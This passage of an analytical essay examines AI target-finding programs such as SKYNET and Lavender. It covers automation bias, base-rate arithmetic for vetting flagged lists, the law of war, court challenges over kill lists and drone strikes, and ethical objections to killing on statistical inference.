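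Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing" for measures that make people stop and think, such as making their own judgment before seeing the advice or writing down a reason why it might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* describes a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations. That task is closer to targeting than choosing ingredients is, since it also involves predicting whether someone is dangerous. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome. An officer whose superiors are demanding more targets would have a strong incentive to skip them.

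Most of these remedies treat over-reliance as a mistake by the individual reviewer. Kahn and colleagues point out that a military can also order its staff to trust a program more than they should. They think the early reports that Lavender reviews took seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. If commanders set that level too low, training reviewers to resist automation bias won't correct it.

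### A good reviewer with a bad list

Even a reviewer with no automation bias can approve mostly the wrong people when almost everyone on the list is wrong. Suppose a program flags 1,000 people, of whom ten (1 percent) are couriers. The reviewer approves 90 percent of the couriers and rejects 90 percent of everyone else, which is better than most people managed in these experiments. She approves nine couriers and 99 other people, so only about 8 percent of the people she approves are couriers.

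Her review multiplies the odds that a person on the list is a courier by nine, because she is nine times as likely to approve a courier as anyone else. What that achieves depends on the list she starts with:

| Share of the program's list that is correct | Share of the approved names that is correct |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

If an agency tested its reviewers on a set of cases where half were real couriers, 90 percent of their approvals would be correct. On the list of 1,000, which includes 990 innocent people, 8 percent of the same reviewers' approvals would be correct. For even half of the approved names to be correct, a reviewer would have to reject all but nine of the innocent people, or about 99.1 percent.

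Automation bias makes this much worse. Suppose she reaches the same conclusions on her own but then reverses half of her rejections because the program flagged the person, a lower rate of reversal than in the simulated drone mission. She now approves about 545 innocent people and nine or ten couriers. The review has achieved very little, because less than 2 percent of the people she approves are couriers.

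A second, equally good reviewer would raise the 8 percent to 45 percent, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. That is unlikely when both read the same phone records.

A bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). How much this would help depends on whether an analyst who reads the same call records without software would count as a non-AI source.

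## The law of attack and the attempts to enforce it in court

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, already requires attackers to verify their targets, whether or not Congress passes that bill. It has no special rules for lists that software produces. But it applies only in an armed conflict, and lawyers disagree about whether many American drone strikes took place in one.

### War or law enforcement

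In a war, a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy fighter who is asleep and threatens nobody, but human rights law forbids such a killing outside war. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits arbitrary killing, and UN principles for police allow intentional lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

A classifier's score cannot meet that standard. Suppose a program correctly identifies the driver whose number ends in 417 as a courier. He carries messages, but that doesn't mean he is about to kill someone. Outside an armed conflict, a strike on him would therefore be unlawful even if the program never made mistakes.

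Fighting between a state and an armed group counts as an armed conflict if the group is organised and the violence is intense or prolonged enough. The United States says it is in a conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and can lawfully attack their members in countries far from Afghanistan. Many international lawyers reject this and assess the fighting in each country separately.

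Pakistan is the hardest case. Its army was fighting the Pakistani Taliban in the north-west, and Afghan insurgents sheltered in the same region. But Pakistan's government publicly protested against the American strikes, and in 2013 the Peshawar High Court ruled them illegal. Germany's federal prosecutor, by contrast, decided the same year that there had been an armed conflict in the area and closed an investigation into a strike that had killed a German citizen.

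Yemen's government was fighting al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, Somalia's was fighting al-Shabaab, and both generally accepted American help. This makes it easier to argue that the United States had joined an existing conflict, though the argument is weaker for years with little fighting and for districts far from it. There is no serious dispute that the law of war applies in Gaza.

A government that attacks people in another country also needs that country's consent or a claim of self-defence, but neither alone makes the attack lawful. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013) that killing a person, even in legitimate self-defence, must also comply with the law of war or human rights law.

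### Is a courier a lawful target?

The most detailed rules on attack are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its basic rule, distinction, requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to attack only fighters and other military targets. The United States and Israel never joined the treaty, which mainly covers wars between states. But both countries accept distinction as customary law, which binds states without a treaty and also applies to wars against armed groups.

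Armed groups rarely wear uniforms, so much depends on who counts as a fighter. Under the Protocol, civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published guidance in 2009 that sets three conditions for direct participation:

- The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or property.
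- The act causes that harm directly, or is an integral part of an operation that does.
- The person means to support one side against the other.

A civilian who meets these conditions regains protection when the act is over. The ICRC considers someone a member of an armed group, and open to attack at any time, only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his regular role involves taking a direct part in the fighting. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists normally don't have this function.

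The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes a broader view, under which people who belong to an enemy armed group are targets even if their job isn't to fight, much like clerks in a regular army. It lists entering the group's safe houses and travelling along its clandestine routes as possible signs of membership. This comes close to treating a travel pattern as evidence of membership, although the manual refers to routes that the group is known to use, and the road from Peshawar to Lahore is not clandestine.

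By the ICRC's test, a man who delivers the order for tomorrow's ambush probably takes a direct part in hostilities, while one who delivers a taped speech to a television station does not. A man who has carried letters between al-Qaeda's leaders for years is somewhere in between, depending on what the letters are for. Under the American approach, he is probably a member of the group and a lawful target.

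A courier's phone metadata may look much the same in all three cases, so even a program that found every courier and nobody else would produce a list of people whose legal status is uncertain. Lavender's training data reportedly included civil defence workers, which is a worse problem because neither approach treats people as fighters merely for working for a Hamas-run ministry.

### How sure an attacker must be

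Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. There is nearly always some doubt, so the rule can't mean that any doubt forbids an attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule applies where substantial doubt remains after an assessment. In its *Galić* judgment (2003), the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone in the attacker's position, with the same information, could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant.

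In 2015 the Pentagon's manual denied that customary law presumes people to be civilians, but a 2023 revision requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military targets. American rules of engagement have also commonly required "positive identification", defined as reasonable certainty that the target is legitimate, but neither this standard nor the manual's gives a percentage for how certain commanders must be.

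Some scores do not meet any plausible version of these standards. If there were 100 couriers to find, only about 1 percent of the phones on the NSA's list would belong to couriers, so nobody could be reasonably certain that a particular phone on the list did.

Defenders of such programs reply that all intelligence is probabilistic. An informant may lie, and a soldier looking through binoculars may mistake a shovel for a rifle. The law has never demanded certainty from either, and a score is only one input among several. This is a good answer to the claim that a probability can never support a lawful attack. It also explains why the law of war lets an agency use a very unreliable score to decide which phones to examine.

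But the other inputs then have to supply nearly all the evidence. The odds are about 88 to 1 against a phone on the NSA's list belonging to a courier. To make it 90 percent likely that the phone is a courier's, the other evidence would have to be about 800 times as likely to turn up for a courier as for an innocent person on the list. A captured letter naming the driver might be that strong, but more records of his travel almost certainly wouldn't be.

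Lavender's reported 90 percent precision is a harder case. Some lawyers might accept 90 percent as reasonable certainty, at least if the figure held for the list in use and "correct" meant membership of an armed wing. But Article 57 also requires the attacker to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not a civilian, and reaching some level of confidence doesn't satisfy this duty. The attacker has to spend another hour checking a list if that would clear most of the innocent people on it and the delay would do the attacker little harm.

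What is feasible depends on the situation. Troops under fire may have seconds to decide, but an army that waits for a man to go home to bed has usually had hours. The Israeli officer who said there was no time to build a case against every junior suspect was describing a shortage of staff for the number of names, which an army could also address by attacking fewer people.

In its *Targeted Killings* judgment (2006), Israel's Supreme Court set conditions for attacking civilians who take part in hostilities. The army must have thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity, it must prefer arrest where feasible, and an independent investigation must follow each attack. A 20-second check that a voice is male is hard to reconcile with these conditions. The army could answer that it was attacking members of an armed group, whom it may target at any time, but it would still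 have to verify that they were members.

An attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake doesn't break the law, even if a civilian dies. This rule protects a pilot who relied on good intelligence that turned out to be wrong. It fits less well when commanders approve thousands of attacks from a list they expect to be 10 percent wrong. They can say of each attack that the target was probably a fighter, while knowing that hundreds of the targets were not. Lawyers can easily miss this problem because they usually assess attacks one at a time.

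### Which patterns of behaviour justify a strike?

The law of war doesn't require an attacker to know a target's name. Soldiers have always fired at strangers in enemy uniform, and a signature strike can be lawful for the same reason. For any signature, Heller asks whether the behaviour would make someone a lawful target if the attacker has understood it correctly, and separately whether the attacker has enough evidence that it is happening.

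Heller examined signatures that journalists and officials had described and found that some were legally adequate, some were not, and others depended on further facts. The table lists five of his examples, with an added column on what phone records could contribute.

| Signature | Heller's verdict under the law of war | What phone records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Handling explosives | Adequate | Almost nothing |
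| Transporting weapons | Adequate | A journey, but not its cargo |
| "Facilitating" a militant group | Depends on the work | Contacts and journeys |
| Consorting with known militants | Inadequate | Calls and meetings |
| Being a man of military age where terrorists operate | Inadequate | Presence in the area |

Phone records are best at revealing the behaviour that Heller considers inadequate grounds for an attack, such as meeting militants or spending time where they are active, neither of which makes a person a fighter. They are poor at showing what someone is carrying or making.

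A courier-like travel pattern is weaker still. The driver's trips between two towns, his many cell towers and his brother's old handset are clues to a role that might make him a target, but they aren't hostile acts, so even a perfect record of them wouldn't be enough. By Heller's reasoning, an attacker who had only the pattern would fail on both questions, because the behaviour is innocent in itself and the evidence that it signifies something else is weak. If troops also intercepted a message arranging for him to deliver detonators, they might have a lawful target, but the legal basis would be the message, and the travel score would only have helped them decide where to look.

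Heller concludes that most signature strikes that the law of war permits would be illegal where human rights law applies. Someone loading weapons into a truck may be a lawful target in a war, but police could normally shoot him only if he posed an immediate threat to life.

### Does target-finding software need a legal review?

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The Pentagon has had its own weapons review policy since the 1970s. A missile clearly needs such a review, but the need is less obvious for a program that ranks phones, because the program damages nothing.

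Klaudia Klonowska argues in *Article 36: Review of AI Decision-Support Systems and Other Emerging Technologies of Warfare* (2022) that the duty can extend to software that informs decisions to attack. This seems right for a program like Lavender if the officers described it accurately, since its list largely determined whom the army bombed. The argument is less convincing for SKYNET, because nobody has shown that it led to a strike. But a narrow reading of Article 36 would oddly require a state to review the guidance system that steers a bomb to a house and not the software that selected the house.

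A single review before deployment would miss later changes that could alter how many civilians the program flags. Lavender's cut-off reportedly changed from day to day, and Unit 8200 said it had updated its systems frequently during earlier fighting. Reviewers would need to know the program's precision at the cut-off officers actually use, in the population they are searching, and check it again after every significant change.

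Recent legal work has focused on what happens after a program makes a recommendation. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo examine how such software is used through the stages of planning an attack. They argue that it can weaken the human judgment that the duty to take precautions depends on, even when a person formally approves each strike. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), Laura Bruun and Bo examine bias, which can lead a force to misidentify civilians who share characteristics with its enemies.

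The ICRC also told the UN secretary-general in 2025 that decision-support systems should assist human judgment, not replace it, and that people remain responsible for the legal assessment. None of these works proposes an error rate above which using a list becomes unlawful. They mostly apply existing duties. Whether reviewers did enough to verify a particular person is a difficult factual question that they leave to someone with access to the records.

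### Two journalists and a kill list

Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist whom the NSA's slides label a member of al-Qaeda, tried to get an American court to examine those records. In March 2017 he and Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist working in Syria, sued President Trump and the heads of several agencies. Both journalists believed they were on the "Kill List", which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* describes as a colloquial name for the people the government considers legitimate targets for killing or capture.

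Suing over a planned killing is difficult. A prisoner can ask a court to review his detention through habeas corpus, but Lawfare's *Judicial Review of Decisions to Kill American Citizens Under the AUMF* points out that there is no precise equivalent for someone the government is trying to kill. (The AUMF is the 2001 law that authorised force against those responsible for the 11 September attacks.) In 2010 Judge John Bates dismissed a suit by the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American member of al-Qaeda who was killed by a drone the next year. Bates nevertheless wondered why the government needed a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but not to kill him.

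Zaidan and Kareem first had to establish standing, which means showing a real or imminent injury that the defendants caused and a court could remedy. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Zaidan had not established standing. She accepted for the sake of argument that he was a journalist who met terrorists for his work and that his name was on a SKYNET list of potential terrorists. The government wanted her to ignore the leaked document because it was supposedly classified, but she let him rely on it.

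To take the next step and infer that Zaidan was on the Kill List, Collyer would have had to assume that everyone on the SKYNET list was on it too, "for which there is no evidence of fact or logic". Zaidan had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked. A connection between the two lists was possible, she wrote, but nothing in his complaint raised it above speculation.

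Collyer's reasoning fits the slides, which don't mention strikes. The complaint also described SKYNET as analysing people's writings and social media posts, whereas the slides describe phone records. Zaidan's lawyers suggested that being on the SKYNET list might lead to capture or interrogation instead of death. Collyer replied that the complaint challenged only the Kill List, and that the newspaper article they cited was inadmissible hearsay. She therefore didn't decide whether the NSA had labelled him fairly or whether the label might have harmed him in other ways.

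The complaint also alleged that President Obama's 2013 guidance on strikes allowed officials to designate people by metadata alone, without knowing who they were. Collyer repeated this as the plaintiffs' claim and made no finding on it. The published guidance has a separate procedure for targets other than identified individuals, but this doesn't show that metadata alone was enough.

Kareem instead cited five airstrikes that he said had narrowly missed him in Syria between June and August 2016. One hit a spot where he had been preparing to film an interview, and another destroyed his team's vehicle while he sat in one nearby. Collyer found it plausible that the United States had targeted him. She dismissed his claims that officials had broken their own rules, because she thought those raised political questions that courts can't answer, but allowed his constitutional claims to continue.

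The government had argued that decisions made "in the field in time of war" were exempt from review. Collyer wasn't persuaded, because officials apparently chose targets in Washington and the government's lawyers never identified the war. The lawyers had also argued that the American role in Syria was too small for the strikes to be American. The dispute over whether a war existed thus came up in court, but only as a question about an American statute.

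Kareem then asked whether the United States had targeted him, on what basis, and whether it had carried out the five strikes. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure could endanger national security. In *Kareem v. Haspel* (2019), decided in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Collyer wrote that there may be no right more essential than due process before the government takes a life. She still dismissed the case, after reading classified statements that Kareem could not see.

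Kareem appealed and lost on a different ground. Henderson (2021) wrote for a three-judge appeals court in *Kareem v. Haspel* that Kareem had never had standing. Syrian and Russian forces were bombing the same areas, and the Syrian government had a record of killing journalists. Kareem had called one missile an American-made Hellfire, but his lawyer conceded that nobody could be certain. Other people were present at each strike, so even an American missile might not have been meant for him.

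The appeals court's view of who probably fired the missiles is convincing on the facts in the complaint. But the ruling shows how hard it would be for someone who really was on such a list to sue. Kareem's lawyers asked how anyone under missile fire could identify who had launched the missile. Any proof was in the government's files, and the government had already persuaded Collyer to keep those files secret.

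The appeals court set aside the trial judge's decision on state secrets and ordered her to dismiss the case for lack of standing. It did not rule on secrecy or on whether a court may review a kill list. Zaidan had not appealed. The Supreme Court refused to hear Kareem's case in November 2021 without giving a reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem’s ‘kill list’ lawsuit*. No judge had examined how SKYNET worked, how often it was wrong or whether anyone had used its results to choose a target, so the journalists' defeat is not evidence that the method was lawful or accurate.

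### Passing a phone's location to an ally

On 17 March 2011, a missile hit an outdoor meeting in Datta Khel, in Pakistan's North Waziristan region, where elders were settling a commercial dispute. It killed Malik Daud Khan, who was presiding, and 49 others, according to his son, Noor Khan. Noor Khan believed that the CIA had fired the missile. He sued in England because the Sunday Times had reported that Britain's GCHQ was giving the Americans the locations of militants' phones.

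His lawyers argued that GCHQ staff could be committing a crime. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something that could assist a crime while believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. Combatant immunity normally gives soldiers a defence to murder, but the lawyers said it didn't protect GCHQ staff because there was no armed conflict in Pakistan, and certainly not one between states. They wanted the court to declare this and to make the foreign secretary publish a policy on when staff could share locations.

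In *Khan v SSFCA* (Moses, 2012), the High Court refused to let the case proceed because English courts don't judge what foreign governments do in exercising their sovereign powers. Khan's lawyers said they were asking only about British staff, but Lord Justice Moses thought the real aim was to get a British court to condemn American strikes. The court would have to consider whether the Americans had committed murder in order to decide whether GCHQ had assisted it.

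Moses also had practical objections. The court had no firm facts because the government would neither confirm nor deny the newspaper report. Guilt would depend on what a particular employee knew, and he thought it "little more than fanciful" that people who gather intelligence have more than an inkling of how others will use it. He added that a parliamentary committee and independent commissioners already oversaw GCHQ, though a special tribunal that hears complaints could reject a complaint from Khan without telling him why.

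The Court of Appeal agreed in January 2014. A summary by the American Society of International Law quotes the court's conclusion that the claims involved "serious criticisms of the acts of a foreign state" however the lawyers presented them. According to WLR Daily's *Regina (Noor Khan) v Secretary of State for Foreign and Commonwealth Affairs* (2014), the court would have refused to rule on the claims on either basis, as a legal bar or as a matter of discretion. The judges did not decide whether sharing locations was lawful or whether there had been an armed conflict in Pakistan.

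The same argument would be even harder to make about metadata that an ally uses to find new suspects. An analyst who sends an ally the current location of a wanted man's phone may well guess that an attack will follow, but one who shares a month of call records from an entire region can't know whom a program will pick out, let alone whether anyone will attack that person. The Serious Crime Act's requirement of belief would probably protect the second analyst, although the records might contribute to more deaths.

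Governments have a separate responsibility under international law. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that helps another commit an unlawful act shares responsibility if it knows the circumstances and the act would also have been unlawful if the helping state had committed it. The rule concerns what the government knows, so ministers can't rely on a junior analyst's ignorance. But lawyers disagree about how much a government has to know, and Khan's case shows that national courts may be unwilling to apply the rule.

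### Ramstein

German judges were more willing to consider American strikes. In August 2012, a drone killed two members of the bin Ali Jaber family in the Yemeni village of Khashamir. Relatives sued in the United States, where an appeals court dismissed the case in 2017 as a political question. They also sued in Germany, because Ramstein, a large American air base, is there. ECCHR, the human rights organisation that supported them, says in *No responsibility, no consequences* that the Americans could not control their drones over Yemen in real time without data that passes through the base.

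The American air force told Germany's defence ministry in 2010 and 2011 that it was building a satellite relay station at Ramstein, partly to control armed drones, and the Germans raised no objection. The family wanted the government to stop the base from being used in such strikes. They lost in Cologne but partly won on appeal in Münster in 2019. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) reports that the Münster court found "factual indications" that some past strikes in Yemen had violated international law, and ordered the government to take steps to ensure that the Americans used Ramstein lawfully. A higher court in Leipzig reversed this ruling in 2020, finding Germany's diplomatic efforts sufficient.

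On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court also ruled against the family, but it established a principle that could help others. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, explain that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, including for foreigners abroad. This becomes a duty that an individual can enforce if two conditions are met:

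1. There is a sufficient link to the German state, which requires a specific contribution of some weight.
2. There is a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate rules that protect life.

In Frau and Brunner's reading, the relay station satisfied the first condition, but the family's case failed on the second. Isolated violations are not enough to meet it, and past violations count only as indications of possible future ones. The judges also gave considerable weight to the German government's view of the law, as long as it was tenable. They found the American interpretation tenable on who counts as a fighter, whom an attacker may target and how much harm to bystanders is acceptable, and they thought American practice complied with that interpretation.

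The court went further into the law of war than the American and English courts had, but it didn't examine how the Americans identified people. A government can hold a defensible view of who is a lawful target and still regularly attack people who don't fit it because its intelligence is bad. The requirement that violations be systematic could make error rates relevant in a future case. Leaked test results showing that most people on a strike list were innocent would be better evidence of a systematic problem than one family's account of one strike.

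A later decision suggests that such cases will remain difficult. In February 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to take up a complaint against German exports of tank parts to Israel. The complaint came from a Palestinian man from Gaza whose wife and infant daughter had been killed in Israeli attacks. Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), by lawyers from the organisation that supported him, says he was denied standing because Germany's export laws already provided general protection. The lawyers were on the losing side, but they reasonably object that an export law doesn't protect anyone unless the government applies it.

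The Ramstein case concerned signals for controlling drones, but German law also restricts the sharing of phone data. Frau and Brunner discuss a 2020 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, must respect fundamental rights even when it monitors foreigners abroad. The judgment also required the BND, before sharing personal data with a foreign agency, to satisfy itself that the agency will handle the data in line with basic human rights. For call records, this would mean asking, before sharing them, how the agency searches them and what happens to the people it flags.

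## Ethical arguments about killing on a statistical inference

Suppose an agency had a program that flagged every courier in Pakistan and nobody else. The driver whose number ends in 417 would be safe, and so would Ahmad Zaidan. Many complaints about target-finding software would no longer apply, because no one who merely had a courier's habits would be killed. Some people would still object that resemblance is the wrong reason to kill anyone, that sorting people by score makes killing too easy, or that no government should record a whole country's calls to find a hundred people. Better engineering doesn't obviously answer any of these objections.

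### Judged by other people's behaviour

On most philosophical accounts, a person becomes liable to be killed through something he has done or is doing, such as taking part in an unjust attack. A score doesn't measure that. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, makes this point about software that predicts reoffending, whose scores reflect how often similar people did something, however good the data. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, describes the intuition behind this objection, which is that showing something is "true of many people just like you" is very different from showing that it is true of you.

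Philosophers test this intuition with imaginary court cases. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson 1986), a cab forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She can't see its colour, but Red Cab operates six of the ten cabs in town, so the chance that the cab was one of theirs is 60 percent. A civil court normally requires only a probability above 50 percent, yet most people are uneasy about making Red Cab pay. Higher odds don't remove the unease. In another case, two men independently shoot at a third, one firing 95 pellets and the other five, and a single pellet kills him. The chance that it came from the first man's gun is 95 percent, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong. Chiao uses the example of a prison yard where 99 of 100 prisoners attack a guard and nobody knows which one stayed out. By the Israeli army's own figure, Lavender's list was like a yard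 where 90 of the 100 took part.

Thomson thinks these cases lack a causal link between the evidence and the particular event. A witness who saw a red cab would supply one, because the cab's colour would explain what the witness saw. The number of red cabs in town has no such connection with the crash. She accepts that the witness may be less reliable than the statistic. Chiao replies that the lack of a causal link can't fully explain the problem. If one of the attackers in the yard had not joined in, the count of attackers would have been 98. The figure therefore depends on what he did, but convicting him on it still seems wrong.

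Phone data can count as individual evidence under Thomson's test. The share of couriers in the driver's district would be merely statistical evidence, like the share of red cabs in her example. But the driver made his journeys himself, and if he were a courier, carrying messages would explain them. They are therefore individual evidence, even if a computer processes them, and Thomson explicitly allows that statistics can qualify. However, delivering goods explains the journeys just as well. Thomson notes that seeing a cab would be weaker evidence if the roads were full of other vehicles disguised as cabs, and Pakistan's roads are full of traders and lorry drivers who look like couriers in the data. For phone records, then, much of the objection about individual evidence becomes an objection about false alarms.

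Defenders of statistical evidence also point out that all identification rests on generalisation. A witness's identification counts as evidence only because people are usually good at recognising faces. Chiao compares two bail hearings. In one, the judge defers to an algorithm that weighs the defendant's age, sex and alleged crime, and in the other, the judge weighs similar facts using personal experience. Both rely on what other defendants have done, but only the algorithm's generalisations have been tested. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) goes further and argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction.

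This reply defeats the claim that it is always wrong to judge people by generalisations. A soldier who fires at an enemy uniform is generalising too. But *Demographic statistics in defensive decisions* (Bolinger, 2019) helps to explain how a uniform differs from a travel pattern. Someone who wears a violent gang's patch has chosen to tell others that he belongs to it, so he has less reason to complain if they believe him. Nobody chooses to send such a message by being young, male or black. Phone habits fall somewhere in between. The driver chose his route and his second-hand handset, but he wasn't using them to tell anyone anything, and he had no idea that they would count against him.

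Jorgensen, who is the same philosopher under a later name, would allow predictive tools in criminal justice only if people can know which facts count against them and can avoid those facts. A secret search for couriers fails this condition, and the agency can't easily fix that by publishing the facts it uses, because couriers would read them too. The condition may be too strict for war, since no army has to tell its enemies how it finds them, but most of the people the NSA scored weren't its enemies.

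*In dubious battle* (Lazar, 2018) argues against a fixed threshold for how sure an attacker must be, like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", and for decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability. As a simple example with invented weights, suppose that killing an innocent person is ten times as bad as failing to save one, and that killing a real militant is not morally bad.

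- If there were 100 couriers to find, the NSA's better list would contain 88 other people for every courier. Attacking everyone on it would be justified only if each courier's death saved more than 880 lives.
- Lavender's reported precision means nine militants for every mistake, so each militant's death would have to save just over one life.
- If each of those strikes also killed four relatives, and each of their deaths counted only as much as a failure to save someone, the figure would rise to about 5.6. A perfect classifier would bring it down only to four.

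In the last case, which is the most realistic for Gaza, most of the moral harm comes from the decision to bomb people at home.

### Does sorting people make killing too easy?

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that treating people as data weakens the restraint that limits killing in war. Their main concern is autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but their examples are much older. Enraged soldiers committed many wartime atrocities, but others were carried out in a calm and orderly way. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by body count, which rewarded troops for killing suspected enemies, and almost anyone in loose black clothing could be a suspect.

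Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part. When someone in authority approves the killing, those who carry it out no longer feel they are making a decision. Routine divides the work into small tasks, so there are fewer moments when anyone might ask whether it is right. Labels strip the victims of their individuality. Renic and Schwarz believe software strengthens all of these effects, partly because it seems neutral and so is hard to challenge. They cite an American intelligence source who said that a person hunted by drones became "just a 'selector' to an analyst", and that staff stopped using the target's name. They also quote Barack Obama admitting that the machinery of the drone programme "started becoming too easy".

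In *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023), Renic and Schwarz extend the argument to The Gospel, the Israeli program that proposes targets for people to approve. They take little comfort in a person making the final decision unless that person still shows restraint and rejects overly broad definitions of the enemy.

The testimony about Lavender describes rushed approvals and demands for more targets, which closely fits this account. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that demands for numbers corrupt the people who have to meet them. Pressure to report high body counts did this in Vietnam without any machine learning. Nobody has compared units under the same pressure with and without such software, so it isn't clear how much the software adds.

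Kevin Jon Heller, the legal scholar who analysed signature strikes, defends autonomous weapons on the grounds that soldiers are prone to fear, anger and many cognitive biases, including neglect of base rates. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) quotes him as writing that, when it comes to obeying the law of war, "humans are the problem, not the solution." The Lavender officer who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier made much the same argument. Heller also complains that objections based on duty or dignity would forbid these weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. The philosopher Deane Baker adds that a weapon only carries out the intentions of whoever uses it.

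Heller's complaint is strong, because it is hard to defend a rule that accepts more civilian deaths so that the killers can be in a better state of mind. But Renic and Schwarz also predict that people who stop seeing targets as individuals will kill more people, including more of the wrong people. If they are right, Heller has a reason to care about restraint too.

They also argue that letting a machine choose whom to kill violates the victim's dignity, however accurate the machine is, because it can't understand what a human life is worth. This argument applies less well to a program that ranks phones, because people still decide whether to attack, but it becomes more relevant as they spend less time reviewing each target. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that one person could approve up to 80 targets an hour with software from Project Maven, or one every 45 seconds.

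### Recording everyone

The NSA scored 55 million phones in its search for couriers. If there were 100 couriers to find, it scored 550,000 phones for each one. A better algorithm would flag fewer innocent people, but the NSA would still record the same number of them.

A search that runs once and deletes its data is plausibly less intrusive than a detective who follows one man, since phone companies keep these records for billing anyway and the program discards nearly all of them. That defence is less convincing when an agency keeps the records and can return to anyone's past whenever it likes. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, the campaign group Article 36 calls for a right to keep one's personal data out of targeting systems and a halt to the use of AI to generate targets. Such a right would be hard to put into practice. People in Pakistan didn't know that the NSA had their records,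 and couriers would be the first to opt out.

The people most at risk are again those who meet militants for their work. After The Intercept revealed the NSA's slide about Zaidan, the press freedom group CPJ (2015) warned that treating ordinary reporting as evidence of terrorism could deter journalists in Pakistan, who routinely interview the Taliban. Bolinger argues more generally that the more strongly people treat a visible trait as a sign of violence, the more often innocent people who share it face mistaken attacks, and the more they have to arrange their lives around that risk. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* makes the related argument that a state which relies on statistics alone at trial leaves defendants wrongfully insecure.

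Some evidence suggests that people in Pakistan did change how they lived because of drone strikes. In 2012, law clinics at Stanford and New York University published *Living Under Drones*, based on more than 130 interviews with victims, witnesses and experts. People from North Waziristan described avoiding funerals and meetings of elders because they feared that a group would attract a strike. Some parents kept their children home from school. Activists who opposed the strikes helped find many of the interviewees, so the report can't show how common these changes were. But the fear of meetings was reasonable, because a drone strike had hit a meeting of elders at Datta Khel the year before.

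The interviews concern drones in general, and there is less evidence about phones. In 2008 the Taliban pressed Afghan phone companies to switch off their towers at night because it believed foreign troops were tracking its fighters through their calls. Where the companies complied, a family with a sick child could no longer phone for help after dark.

A more accurate program wouldn't necessarily change any of this, because people respond to what they believe about a secret system. For a journalist who doesn't know how often the program is wrong, the cautious choice is to stop calling the Taliban.

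### Compared with what?

Defenders of these programs can fairly argue that the alternatives also kill innocent people. Without a program, an agency might rely on informants, like the business rival who falsely accused Haji Matin in Kunar, or on a tired analyst's hunch. It might also bomb a wider area because it can't find the person it wants. Nobody publishes the error rates of these methods, whereas staff can measure a program's errors by running it on people whose status they know, then adjust it and test it again. A program also applies the same test to everyone, without the influence of personal grudges. If it finds a courier who leads investigators to a planned bombing, then forgoing it would let people die who are as innocent as the driver.

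This argument requires only that the program be better than the alternatives, so an objector who points to a 10 percent error rate should say what the alternative's error rate is. But defenders can't claim measurable errors as an advantage of the program when nobody has measured them properly. Chapa argues that armed forces have a duty to reduce the uncertainty of AI systems by improving the algorithms and teaching commanders how the algorithms fail. Schwarz and Renic show how flimsy the available figures can be. They point out that Heller supported his optimism about machine recognition with a company's claim of 94.78 percent accuracy and a promotional video for a product that detects weapons in shopping malls and hotels.

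The comparison also assumes that the program replaces a worse way of choosing the same targets. According to the officers, Lavender instead let the army add tens of thousands of junior suspects in Gaza. Renic and Schwarz, writing about The Gospel, call expansion "the point and outcome" of such systems. For a man the army would never otherwise have looked for, the alternative to a strike based on a score was no strike. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) also disputes the claim that AI makes targeting more precise and spares civilians. The defence is much stronger for a program that only produces leads.

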